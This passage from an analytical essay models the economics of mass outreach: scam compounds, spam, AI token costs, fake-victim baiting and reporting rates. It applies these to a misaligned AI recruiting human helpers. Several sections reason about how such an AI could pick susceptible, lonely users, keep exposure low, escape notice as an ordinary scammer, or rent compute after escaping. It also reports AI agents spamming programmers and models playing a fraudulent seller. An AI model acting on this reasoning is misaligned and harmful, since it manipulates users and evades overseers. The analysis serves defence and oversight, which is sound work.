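| 1,000,000 | Nearly all | Nearly all | 82% |

As the cost of a conversation (C) falls, sorting stops being worthwhile. If 1% of people are viable and the gain is 10,000 times the cost, the AI does best by talking to almost everyone, including the slow repliers and doubters whom the compounds would have dropped. If only one person in a million is viable, the AI would leave 95% of viable people unapproached at the same ratio. At rates that low, sorting stops being worthwhile only when a conversation costs almost nothing compared with what a helper is worth.

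AI conversations may already be cheap enough for some scams. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten AI models played both the buyers and a seller who offers free furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. For four of the models, running the seller cost less than half a cent per payment, and the fee was $35 or $70. Even if real people paid thousands of times less often than the simulated buyers, the fees would still cover the cost of the AI.

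The most suspicious type of buyer paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller played along, compared with about 90% for the other types. A human scammer might not bother with these buyers, but at a fraction of a cent per conversation there is little reason to skip them. Squire's costs cover only the conversation, while a real scam also needs a listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money.

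Cheap conversation also lets criminals tailor more of their attacks. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that computer criminals have had to choose between crude attacks on millions of people and careful attacks on a few, because careful attacks take human effort. Language models could make careful attacks on ordinary people profitable. An episode of the podcast Complex Systems, *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, discusses an elaborate fake hiring process that hit at least five people in the community around Rust, a programming language.

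Suppose the viable people in Herley's one-in-100 example fall into 20 equal groups, each of which responds to a different pitch. The scammer then gets one-seventeenth as many victims, because each group by itself is barely worth pursuing. If the cost of an approach falls to a twentieth, people lose this protection and he gets as many victims as before.

Automation might only move the sorting to a later stage if people still have to handle the last step. Insiders said the final stage of a romance scam was too important to automate. A gang that automated everything else would have far more victims ready for that stage than its senior staff could handle, and would have to choose among them. An AI recruiting helpers for itself might not need human staff for the final stage.

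### Exposure is also a cost

Even a free conversation can put someone with something to hide at risk of being caught. Herley leaves this risk out because he assumes that internet criminals face a negligible risk of arrest. He is probably right about scammers, since Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of those behind romance-baiting scams. Cognition and Culture, however, counts the risk of being reported as a disadvantage for con artists.

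Automation might even make scammers harder to find. Greenberg quotes Erin West, a former prosecutor who runs an anti-scam organisation, calling the compounds investigators' "big window" into the industry. A gang that used AI instead of captive workers could operate from an apartment.

A misaligned AI inside a company's chatbot has much more to lose, since one convincing report could lead the company to withdraw every copy. For such an AI,

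**C = cost of talking + (chance that a failed attempt exposes the AI × what the AI would lose)**

Suppose, for illustration, that exposure would be as bad for the AI as losing 1,000 helpers, and that one failed attempt in a million leads to exposure. Then each failed attempt carries an expected loss of a thousandth of a helper, even if talking takes no resources. G is 1,000 times C, so approaching everyone is worthwhile only if more than about one person in 1,000 is viable. If the share is one in a million, the AI does best by approaching only about 0.2% of the viable people, as the table shows.

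This reply seems right for an AI that is doing well and wants to stay hidden. It is weaker for an AI that has already been discovered, or that expects its developer to replace it next month anyway, because it has little left to lose.

A cautious AI also has to know which people to select. Herley describes a catch-22. When viable people are rare, the effort is worthwhile only with a very accurate score, but building one might take hundreds of examples of viable people. If one person in a million is viable, an AI would have to ask about 100 million people to find its first hundred. At the invented exposure risk, asking that many people would expose it about 100 times.

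An AI could try to identify users who might comply from other evidence, such as fraud records or signs that a user is attached to it, but susceptibility to one kind of request only partly predicts susceptibility to another.

### Fake victims

Herley suggested giving scammers more false positives to sort through. Hobbyists called scambaiters already did this by hand, posing as victims to waste scammers' time. AI lets defenders do it on a larger scale.

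Adding fake victims has a smaller effect than Herley's thousandfold figure might suggest. In his main example, nine fakes for every real person would lower the viable share from one in ten to one in 100. The scammer would then approach 34% of viable people instead of 82%, so the number of victims would fall by a little more than half. It wouldn't fall 24-fold, because the number of viable people stays the same. Fakes that looked especially promising would reduce the number of victims further.

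Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, studied a system that used a ChatGPT model to email known scammers. Over five months it contacted 2,638 addresses and exchanged 18,797 messages with them. A person reviewed every message before it went out, and for about a month could also edit the drafts.

Of the scammers contacted, 48.7% replied, and about half of the addresses that didn't reply had already stopped working. In 466 cases (17.7% of the total), the scammer revealed an account for receiving payments, which defenders could report to banks. The study reports a rate of 31.7% among scammers who replied, although its own counts imply about 36%. Getting the account details took 10.3 messages on average.

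The scammers' messages were about four times as long as the fake victims', which suggests that the system wasted some of the scammers' effort, though they may have pasted much of the text. The study measured replies and disclosures but did not measure lost income. It was small compared with the industry. If the 260 or so conversation workers in the Myanmar division each handled two dozen chats at once, that division alone would have had over 6,000 conversations going at any moment.

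Scammers will presumably respond by looking for fakes. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a contest in which both sides use AI. The simulated scammer isn't told whether it is talking to a victim or a baiter. After each exchange, it updates its estimate using Bayes' rule, then decides whether to continue, test the other party or give up. It gains 100 points when a victim pays and loses five points for every turn with a baiter.

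The scammer starts losing money on average once baiters make up between 55% and 60% of the people it talks to. At that point it still gets money from about half of the real victims it meets, but it meets too few of them. Baiters collect the most account details, roughly 81 disclosures per 1,000 conversations, when they make up about 45% of contacts. Above that, the scammer becomes so suspicious that it abandons most conversations before revealing anything.

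When Satyam and colleagues cut the scammer's cost per turn to an eighth, its average profit per conversation rose from 29 to 40 points and it stopped abandoning conversations. Because it stayed longer, it also revealed its accounts to 32% of baiters, up from 22%. This supports the view that scammers sort less but expose themselves more when conversations cost less.

Better detection helps the scammer only if the baiters don't improve too. When the scammer became perfect at reading the available clues and the baiters stayed the same, the disclosure rate fell from 23% to 2%. When both sides improved together, it rose to 37%.

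Satyam and colleagues chose the payoffs behind these percentages and don't offer the percentages as forecasts. Fake victims could make up more than half of the people scammers talk to only with a vastly larger effort than the 2025 deployment. Even then, wasting an AI's time would achieve little because its conversations cost almost nothing, so fake victims would be useful mainly for exposing it.

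The same method could work against an AI that recruits its own users. A company could create simulated users who seem lonely, devoted and eager to help, and see what the AI asks of them. If one in 100 of the users the AI judged most promising were fake, the AI would have a 63% chance of approaching at least one fake user in its first 100 requests.

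## What does a long AI conversation cost?

Spammers can afford millions of failures per sale because each additional email costs almost nothing. An AI conversation is also cheap, but it can cost thousands of times as much as an email, and its cost grows faster than its length.

### The price of spam

Rao and Reiley's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million* reports their estimate that sending spam cost $20 to $50 per million emails. A set of MIT course notes, also called *The economics of spam*, gives a retail price of $60 per million, and Gizmodo's *Inside the big business of spam botnets* reports that the operators of the Cutwail botnet typically charged $100 to $500. At these prices, one email cost between 0.002 and 0.05 cents.

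Even at these prices, spam can lose money when hardly anyone responds. At $60 per million, Storm's pharmacy emails would have cost about $740 per attempted purchase, which was worth only about $100 on average. According to the course notes, people who run their own botnet pay much less than the retail price, which may be how such campaigns made money. At the same $60 per million, Storm's malware emails would have cost only $11 to $16 per success.

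### Why long chats cost more than their length suggests

AI companies charge by the token, which averages about three-quarters of an English word. A language model keeps no memory of a chat between replies, so it has to process the whole history again before each reply.

Call one message from the person plus the AI's reply a turn, and suppose that each turn adds t tokens, half from each side. The model reads t/2 tokens before its first reply, 3t/2 before its second and 5t/2 before its third. Over n turns, the reading adds up to

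**n² × t / 2**

In a conversation of 200 turns of 100 tokens each, the AI reads two million tokens, or 100 times the length of the chat. It writes only 10,000. Doubling the number of turns quadruples the number of tokens it reads.

Caching makes most of this reading cheaper, because the company stores the model's processed version of the earlier chat and charges much less to reuse it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists caches that last only five minutes or an hour, so they don't help much if the person takes half a day to reply.

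An AI has less to read if earlier messages are summarized. In the app experiment by Gressel and colleagues, the AI started each day with the last 20 messages and short summaries of the previous days. If an AI reads 2,000 tokens per turn this way, it reads 400,000 tokens over 200 turns, and doubling the number of turns only doubles the reading. But the AI loses any detail that the summary leaves out, which could be a problem if it is posing as an attentive friend.

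### The bill at late-2026 prices

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the leading models, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model, costs 10 cents and 50 cents. Putting text in a five-minute cache costs a quarter more than reading it normally. Reusing it costs 20 cents per million tokens for Fable and one cent for Haiku. At these prices, the 200-turn chat would cost:

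| How the AI handles the history | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads everything at full price | $16.40 | 20.5 cents |
| Caching, all 200 turns in one sitting | $1.00 | 2.7 cents |
| Caching, 20 turns a day for ten days | $1.87 | 3.8 cents |
| Summaries without caching | $3.60 | 4.5 cents |

The caching rows assume that the person answers within five minutes during each sitting. The table leaves out the AI's instructions and any reasoning it writes before replying. If Fable wrote 500 tokens of reasoning per turn, the conversation would cost $4 more.

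Anthropic cut the price of reusing cached text by 75% in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*). It cut the reduced price by 20% in November (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Reading cached text in the ten-day chat now costs 38 cents with the leading model, down from $1.89 before September.

### Cost per complier

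Dividing the cost of a conversation by the compliance rate (p) gives the cost per complier. The table uses rounded costs for the ten-day chat of 4 cents with Haiku and $2 with Fable.

| Cost per conversation | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | $4 | $400 | $40,000 |
| $2 | $200 | $20,000 | $2 million |

In the invented building example, a million conversations at $2 each would cost $2 million and put 20 people outside the building, or $100,000 per person. The AI could hire a crowd for far less. Long conversations at that price make sense only for favours that are hard to buy, or when an offer of money would look suspicious.

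Fable's conversations cost about 50 times as much as Haiku's, so Fable would need a compliance rate about 50 times as high to match Haiku's cost per complier. That seems unlikely for small requests, where even the gap between AI and human persuaders is probably no more than fivefold. But a better model may need fewer tokens. Franzen reports that on one coding test, Fable cost $6.72 per task and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 for nearly the same score, although Opus's price per token is half of Fable's.

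Cost matters much less when an AI needs help from someone with a particular job. If only 1,000 people have that job, talking to all of them at $2 each costs $2,000, so the AI might as well use the most persuasive model it can get.

### Ending unpromising chats early

The first few turns of a chat are very cheap because there is little history to read. With caching, ten turns with Fable cost about 3 cents.

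Suppose the AI ends the conversation with 95% of people after ten turns and spends the full $2 on each of the other 5%. The average conversation then costs about 13 cents. At a compliance rate of one in 10,000, the cost per complier falls from $20,000 to about $1,300, provided the AI never drops anyone who would have complied. If it drops half of the people who would have complied, the cost per complier is about $2,600, which is still a large saving, but the AI gets half as many compliers.

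Better judgement can't lower the cost much further, because the AI has to talk to everyone for ten turns before it can choose. At 3 cents each, those first ten turns alone cost about $300 per complier.

### Paying for attention

Getting a stranger to start chatting can cost far more than the chat. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people and found that a short chat with an AI changed opinions about as much as a campaign video did. In the first experiment, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition was still about five percentage points higher roughly a month later.

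The researchers then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot and divided the cost per conversation by that five-point effect.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ads on Meta's platforms, plus $1 for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

They estimated that ordinary campaign ads cost $100 per persuaded voter. In the first row, running the AI accounted for about 5 cents of the $3.68, and advertising for the rest. If an AI found strangers through ads at the same price and one in 10,000 complied, advertising alone would cost about $36,000 per complier, so cheaper tokens would make little difference. Spam would cost less than ads, but filters would stop much more of it.

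Chen and colleagues have much stronger evidence that attention is expensive than that chatbots are cheaper than campaign ads. For the comparison with ads, they assumed that a chatbot would work as well in real life as in their experiment, but that ads would be only 1% as effective. They took the 1% from the most pessimistic of 12 experts. The median expert said 14%, which would bring the cost of ads down to about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may favour the chatbot.

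### What scammers would pay

In late 2024 and 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that forced labour was still cheaper than AI, which may well have been true at the time. Suppose a gang spends $10 a day (an invented figure) on a captive worker who handles 24 chats at once. A ten-day chat then costs the gang about $4. With Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-priced model from 2025, the 200-turn chat costs $6.15 without caching and $1.13 with it, at the prices Anthropic still lists. With Haiku 5.5 and caching, the same chat now costs 4 cents. If a model that cheap can hold a victim's interest, the insiders' comparison is out of date.

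Short scams cost even less. In Squire's November 2026 free-furniture test, running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. The typical successful conversation ended on the third turn, so there was little history to reread.

The cost per conversation is more useful than the payment rates, which are weak evidence about real people because the buyers were AI models that had been told they were in a simulation. Conversations cost 1.5 cents on average, including the buyer's side, which a real scammer wouldn't pay for. If one real buyer in 10,000 paid, that would come to $150 per payment, more than the $70 fee. With the cheapest model, it would be $10 or less. At that compliance rate, a scammer would need a cheap model to make a profit.

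The models also differed in whether they took the money. Grok 4.7 refused to play the seller in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to play, but in 88 of its 113 conversations as the seller, it let the buyer pay nothing until the furniture arrived. This happened 188 times across all the models. In some of these conversations the model openly declined to follow the script, but others looked like ordinary sales. Squire argues that counting refusals misses much of what protected the buyers.

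This behaviour raises a fraudster's costs, since he pays for conversations that seem to be going well but earn nothing. Opus cost about 13 cents per payment, the most of any model, mainly because it rarely took one. But a fraudster can switch models, and a model that recognises a possible scam may still take the money, as the seller did in 133 conversations. The test also gives little evidence about a misaligned AI, which would be pursuing its own goals instead of following a scammer's instructions.

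### How many conversations can run at once?

A rough cost estimate can start with the model's size. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, has 284 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 13 billion of them for each token, according to Doubleword, which hosts it. Each of those 13 billion takes about two arithmetic operations, so one token takes about 26 billion operations.

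A server with eight AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40% of that in practice, could process about 120,000 tokens a second. In the ten-day chat with caching, the average reply requires reading about 550 new tokens and writing about 50, so the server could produce about 200 replies a second. If each person sends one message a minute, the server could handle 12,000 conversations at once. Without caching, it could handle only about 700.

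A thousand of these servers could hold 12 million conversations at once and send about 17 billion replies a day. That is about seven times the 2.5 billion messages ChatGPT handles daily, though ChatGPT's answers are usually much longer than 50 tokens and may come from larger models. The estimate is probably too high, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at processing it, and storing thousands of chats takes a lot of memory. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, one server could replace dozens of human scammers.

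Someone without servers can rent access to a model. DeepSeek has limited customers to 2,500 simultaneous requests for V4 Flash, but each request lasts only as long as the model takes to reply. If a reply takes two seconds and each person needs one a minute, that limit is enough for 75,000 conversations at once.

### Who pays

A fraudster who rents a model pays for every failed conversation and pays to get the attention of everyone he contacts. Unless he is using stolen accounts, he has to recover these costs from the few people who comply.

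An AI that has escaped its developer's control would have to rent or steal computing power. Any power it used for conversations would be unavailable for other things, such as earning money or running more copies of itself. If it values a helper at $5,000, it shouldn't spend $20,000 on conversations to find one. It might spend that much to find a helper who could get it a secure place to run.

When a misaligned AI runs inside a popular chatbot, the chatbot's operator pays for the computing. The operator has also already attracted the users, and most of the conversations would have happened anyway. A compliance rate of one in a million therefore costs the AI no more money than a rate of one in 100, though every extra request adds to the risk of exposure.

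The company might not notice the cost either. If the AI drew one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users into an extra $2 worth of conversation, the total would be $1.6 million, which could easily be a small part of the computing costs of a service that size.

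## How soon does someone report the approach?

Even if a company doesn't notice what an AI's recruiting costs, one of its users may tell it. An AI that asks ten million people for help will probably find both the rare person who complies and the rare person who reports it to the company, the police or a newspaper.

### Compliers before the first report

Call the share of conversations that end in such a report the reporting rate, q. Suppose each conversation ends in compliance with probability p, in a report with probability q, and otherwise in nothing. The conversations that end in nothing don't affect which comes first. Of the others, a share p / (p + q) end in compliance, so that is the chance of gaining at least one complier before the first report. The expected number of compliers before the first report is

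**p / q**

If p is one in 10,000 and q is one in 1,000, the expected number of compliers before the first report is 0.1, and the chance of gaining even one is about 9%. Contacting more people doesn't help. Ten million conversations would produce 1,000 compliers and 10,000 reports, but the first report would arrive after about 1,000 conversations on average.

An AI that needs several helpers is less likely to get them all before someone reports it, because the chance of gaining k compliers first is p / (p + q) raised to the power k. If people complied exactly as often as they reported, the chance of getting 20 compliers before the first report would be about one in a million. For that chance to reach one half, compliance would have to be about 28 times as common as reporting. Larger requests probably lower the ratio of compliance to reporting, since fewer people agree to them and more people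 find them alarming.

### Ignored reports and slow responses

The result weakens if one report isn't enough to prompt action. If nobody acts until R reports have arrived, the expected number of compliers is R × p/q. At the same rates, waiting for 1,000 reports means an expected 100 compliers.

The response also takes time, and the AI's other conversations continue in the meantime. If it holds c conversations a day and the response takes D days, the expected total is

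**R × p / q + c × D × p**

The table uses the same p and q and assumes a million conversations a day.

| Reports needed (R) | Delay after the last of them (D) | Expected compliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 day | 100 |
| 1,000 | None | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 200 |
| 1,000 | 30 days | 3,100 |

A one-day delay raises the first figure a thousandfold, so the number of conversations matters after all if the AI can hold them in parallel. An AI that started ten million ten-minute conversations at once would have found all 1,000 compliers before anyone read the first report.

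But those people would only have agreed to act. Someone who promises today to rent an office next month may hear about the AI on the news before signing the lease. Speed therefore helps most with acts that people can finish immediately.

Some requests are so ordinary that almost nobody would think to report them. If one person in 100 agrees to answer a harmless-looking question and one in a million reports it, an average of 10,000 people will agree before the first report. The AI can't get help with everything this way, because some tasks look suspicious however it words the request.

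### How often people report

Employers' fake phishing emails give the best evidence, because researchers can count clicks and reports for the same message. At the university Hydari and colleagues studied, employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6%, or about two clicks for every report. The company studied in *Phishing in Organizations* added a reporting button to its email program. Frequent computer users reported 22% of the fake emails, and employees who used only specialised software reported 7.6%. Employees overall clicked on 5.67%, so there were at least four reports for every three clicks.

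These reporting rates are probably much higher than an AI would face outside a workplace. Employers want staff to report suspicious emails and often train them to do so. The email-security firm SpamTitan describes an industry report in which the reporting rate was 5% normally and 21% among recently trained employees. Someone who receives a strange message at home has had no such training and may not know whom to tell.

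Fraud victims seldom tell the authorities. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission in 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% of victims complained to somebody other than family and friends, most often the seller. Only 4.8% complained to a government agency or to a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Around 20% of debt-relief victims did so, compared with less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product, perhaps because many of those buyers never realised it was a fraud.

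Anderson's percentages describe people who had already complied, so they can't replace q, which also covers people who refused. If only compliers reported, and 4.8% of them did, an AI could expect about 20 compliers before the first report. Reports from refusers would lower that number, but nobody seems to have measured how often refusers contact the authorities.

Other estimates of underreporting compare sums of money, and they vary widely. Older Americans reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, while the FTC estimates their true losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. The reported share of the money lost could be between 3% and 24%. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts online losses in 2025 at over seven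 times the amount reported to the FBI. A better official figure may not come soon, since the FBI disagreed with a recommendation from GAO, the US government's auditor, to develop a government-wide estimate.

The reporting rate is lowest when measured against every scam attempt. *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, a Reuters investigation reprinted in Gulf Times, describes internal Meta documents estimating that the company's users were exposed to 22 billion scam attempts a day in 2024, not counting paid ads. In 2023, Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, or roughly one report per 1.5 million attempts. The two figures come from different years. The attempts also include fake listings and profiles that people may have scrolled past, so the rate per conversation must be far higher.

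| Who could have reported | To whom | Reporting rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent computer users sent a fake phishing email | Employer | 22% of emails | *Phishing in Organizations* |
| University employees sent a fake phishing email | Employer | 5.6% of emails | Hydari and colleagues |
| Fraud victims | Anyone except family and friends | 45% of victims | Anderson |
| Fraud victims | Government or Better Business Bureau | 4.8% of victims | Anderson |
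| Users exposed to unpaid scams | Meta | About 1 per 1.5 million attempts | Calculated from Gulf Times |

### How quickly reports arrive, and from whom

People who fall for a phishing email usually do so before anyone has reported it. They take a median of 49 seconds, according to DomainTools' *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a summary of research by the telecoms company Verizon. In *Phishing in Organizations*, about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour.

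Reports can still come fast enough to stop a campaign. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees of a company received the same phishing email, between eight and 25 would report it, and one would very probably do so within five minutes. Over five months, the researchers identified 252 large phishing campaigns from 918 reports of real malicious emails, an average of fewer than four reports per campaign. An automatic filter sorted the reports first, which saved staff from reading thousands of reports about harmless emails and ordinary spam.

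A small share of people do much of the reporting. In the university study, employees who had reported one fake email reported the next 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for everyone else. Reporting is more concentrated on Twitter, where some people post warnings about phishing. *Evaluating the effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter* (2021) found that one of 701 accounts had posted 48.2% of the reported links. *Canary in Twitter Mine* (2023) counted 32,813 reports from 9,025 users. Security experts averaged 610 reports each and non-experts averaged 1.95, which implies that about 25 experts sent nearly half of the reports.

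An AI that writes to ten million random people will reach many of these habitual reporters, but it may avoid most of them if it chooses lonely, devoted users instead, which would lower q and raise p. If 10% of the chosen users complied and 1% reported, the AI could expect ten people to comply before the first report, a hundred times as many as in the first example. Defenders who pose as promising victims would raise q again, because they would all report the request.

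### Strangers and insiders

People who are part of a secret sometimes expose it too. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used three scandals to estimate how often this happens: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, misleading forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and used that to estimate the chance that any one insider would expose it in a given year.

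The surveillance programme, with up to 30,000 insiders over six years, gave a rate of about four in a million. Tuskegee, with up to 6,700 over 25 years, gave about the same rate. The FBI case, with 500 over six years, gave about one in 4,000. At the lowest rate, only about 2,500 people can share a secret for five years if the chance of exposure is to stay below 5%.

*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the formula for groups whose size changes, but did not change these estimates. Even for groups of constant size, the formula doesn't suit very large groups, because it never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year.

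Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes's estimates may be too high because he used only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted an institution's whole staff as insiders, which makes the estimates too low. If only 300 of the 30,000 people at the National Security Agency had known about the programme (an invented number), the rate per insider would be 100 times as high. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's point that the three whistleblowers worked for the institutions and discovered what others were doing, so they weren't conspirators themselves.

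These objections seem right, and they leave the true rate very uncertain. Even a correct rate for insiders would be a poor substitute for q, because insiders could lose their careers and colleagues by reporting, and some would be admitting to a crime, while a stranger who refuses an AI's request loses nothing by reporting it. But fewer reports from insiders may be needed before somebody acts, since an insider may have documents to show a journalist and the stranger has only an odd chat.

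Grimes's estimates are more relevant to the people who say yes, since they become insiders. If 20 helpers kept the secret as well as his insiders did, the chance of them exposing the AI within a year would be at most about 0.5%. People tricked into helping would probably be much less discreet. In *Phishing in Organizations*, 6% of employees who did something dangerous, such as entering a password, reported the email immediately afterwards. If 20 deceived helpers reported at the same rate, there would be a 71% chance of at least one immediate report.

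### Why scams survive millions of reports

Americans filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The FTC brought 40 enforcement actions in the 2025 fiscal year, or one for every 75,000 reports. Other agencies use the same reports for their own cases, so the overall enforcement rate is somewhat higher.

Many scammers are hard to reach. Gathering evidence abroad can require a foreign court's help, and some countries won't enforce American penalties. The FTC concedes that the threat of a civil case won't always deter people already willing to commit crimes, so it focuses much of its effort on companies that give foreign scammers access to American customers, such as payment processors and internet phone providers.

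Platforms can act more quickly, but often don't. The Meta documents show that in 2023 the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports about scam messages. If each report has an independent 4% chance of leading to action, the platform acts after 25 reports on average, and the expected number of compliers in the first example rises from 0.1 to 2.5. Meta hoped to reduce the share of valid reports it dismissed to 75%, which would lower the expected number to 0.4.

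Meta gave advertisers even more leeway. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, and some large ones could collect more than 500 without being blocked. Meta's spokesman said the documents gave a selective view, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

One case in the investigation roughly fits the formula. A hacker took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimates that she and her friends sent Meta more than 100 reports. Before Meta took the account offline, the scammer defrauded at least five people, including a former colleague of the recruiter who lost C$40,000. That is about one victim for every 20 reports, so acting on the first report would probably have prevented all or nearly all of the losses.

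Scammers can keep operating despite this many reports because each one usually threatens only an account or a website, which they can replace. They only need the next person to believe this particular offer, even if the public knows that cryptocurrency scams exist.

### Would an AI get the same treatment?

A small incident suggests that people may respond faster to an AI that bothers strangers. In December 2025, AI agents in a public experiment called AI Village were told to perform "random acts of kindness". They sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, as described in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. At least three recipients complained, including Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. The agents then stopped and began designing an opt-in system.

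Three complaints from a few hundred emails is a reporting rate of around 1%, and those emails only said thank you. But the recipients were well known and had large audiences, and everyone could see who was running the agents. Complaints from ordinary people about an anonymous sender would carry much less weight.

Whether one report is enough probably depends on where the AI is. If a popular chatbot asks its users for secret help, the company can check a report against its logs, and it has a strong reason to act because it risks a scandal. But the company would first have to take the report seriously, and a true report could look like delusion or role-play.

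An escaped AI that writes to strangers from fake accounts might look like any other scammer. Its targets might report a scam without suspecting an AI, and the platform would delete the account without looking further. Such an AI could survive thousands of reports, as scammers do, until someone connected the reports. The same goes for a human fraudster who uses an AI, because the authorities have no special reason to treat him differently from other fraudsters.

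### Which aims need secrecy

A report matters only if exposure would stop the AI from getting what it wants. Hagen discusses the philosopher David Coady's argument that an exposed conspiracy hasn't necessarily failed, because many need only temporary or imperfect secrecy. A campaign that collects money or petition signatures can continue despite newspaper coverage, as long as enough people haven't read the articles or don't care. For aims like these, p/q matters little, and the original product N × r × p × f is a better guide to the result.

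Other aims require secrecy for a few hours or days. People who recruit saboteurs need it until the damage is done, and an AI trying to gather a crowd at a building needs it until the crowd arrives. In these cases, how quickly the company responds matters more than how soon someone first reports the approach. If the crowd is due on Saturday and the company acts on Monday, the report won't prevent the gathering.

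The AI is most vulnerable when its helpers have to work unnoticed for months, for example by hosting it on a rented server or doing laboratory work. Anyone who refuses to help, or who agrees and later has second thoughts, can then end the project by reporting it. With p at one in 10,000 and q at one in 1,000, the chance of recruiting two laboratory assistants before the first report is less than 1%. This doesn't include the risk of a report after they start work.

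## Do human-run scams and propaganda set a limit on AI outreach?

Criminals and governments have been contacting strangers on a huge scale for years, using people to do the work an AI would do. Their results may be close to the most that mass outreach can achieve, in which case an AI would probably gain some money but little power. Or human limitations may have held them back, and an AI could achieve much more.

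### The scam compounds of Southeast Asia

At least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia, according to estimates that the UN human rights office considers credible. *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026) describes how gangs lured people from at least 66 countries with fake job offers, then beat or tortured those who missed their targets. The largest compounds cover more than 500 acres, while smaller operations run from apartments and hotels. Gressel and colleagues identified over 500 suspected sites in four countries.

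Nobody has counted the people these workers contact. If 87% of the 300,000 workers chat with targets, as in the Myanmar division, and each handles two dozen chats at once, they have about six million conversations going at any moment. The real number may be much lower, because many of the workers run other kinds of scam.

Estimates of the money vary widely because they count different things. The table combines Mishra's figures with three other sets. The first is from a UN report covered in Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026). The second is from Chainalysis, a blockchain research company whose head of cyber threat intelligence testified to the US Senate (Burns Koven, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). The third is from the FBI, as reported in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose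 billions* (2026).

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scam operations' annual revenue worldwide | About $64 billion | Mishra |
| Scam operations' annual revenue in the Mekong region | Over $43.8 billion | Mishra |
| Victims' losses in the Asia-Pacific region, 2025 | $88.3–114.1 billion | Associated Press |
| Cryptocurrency scams worldwide, 2025 | At least $14 billion, probably over $17 billion | Burns Koven |
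| Losses from internet crime reported to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion, including $11.4 billion involving cryptocurrency | FOX 5 Atlanta |

The regional losses include money that went to scammers outside the compounds. The Chainalysis figure covers only cryptocurrency and is probably too low even for that, since the FBI's cryptocurrency total is already two-thirds as large. That total may include crimes other than scams, though. The FBI's internet crime centre, IC3, lists losses of $8.6 billion from investment fraud and $929 million from romance and similar confidence scams. Much of this money probably goes to Southeast Asia. An earlier UN report, covered by AsiaNews (2025), attributed $4.4 billion of $5.6 billion in American losses to scam centres there.

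Dividing the Mekong revenue by 300,000 workers gives about $146,000 per worker a year. One Thai victim had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or being sold to another compound. Over 300 working days, that target comes to $2.85 million, about 20 times the average. If such targets are common, most workers must miss them, so fear alone doesn't seem to make people good at scamming.

The gangs have also bought protection. Some victims saw police enter compounds and take payments from managers, and others described immigration officers who seemed to be working with the recruiters.

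Governments have had trouble shutting the industry down. Cambodia announced in August 2026 that it had closed over 700 compounds, and more than 3,400 suspects were awaiting trial (CNA, *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds*, 2026). Yet Amnesty International had identified 86 compounds there in April, up from 53 a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says*, 2026). The two counts must use different definitions of a compound.

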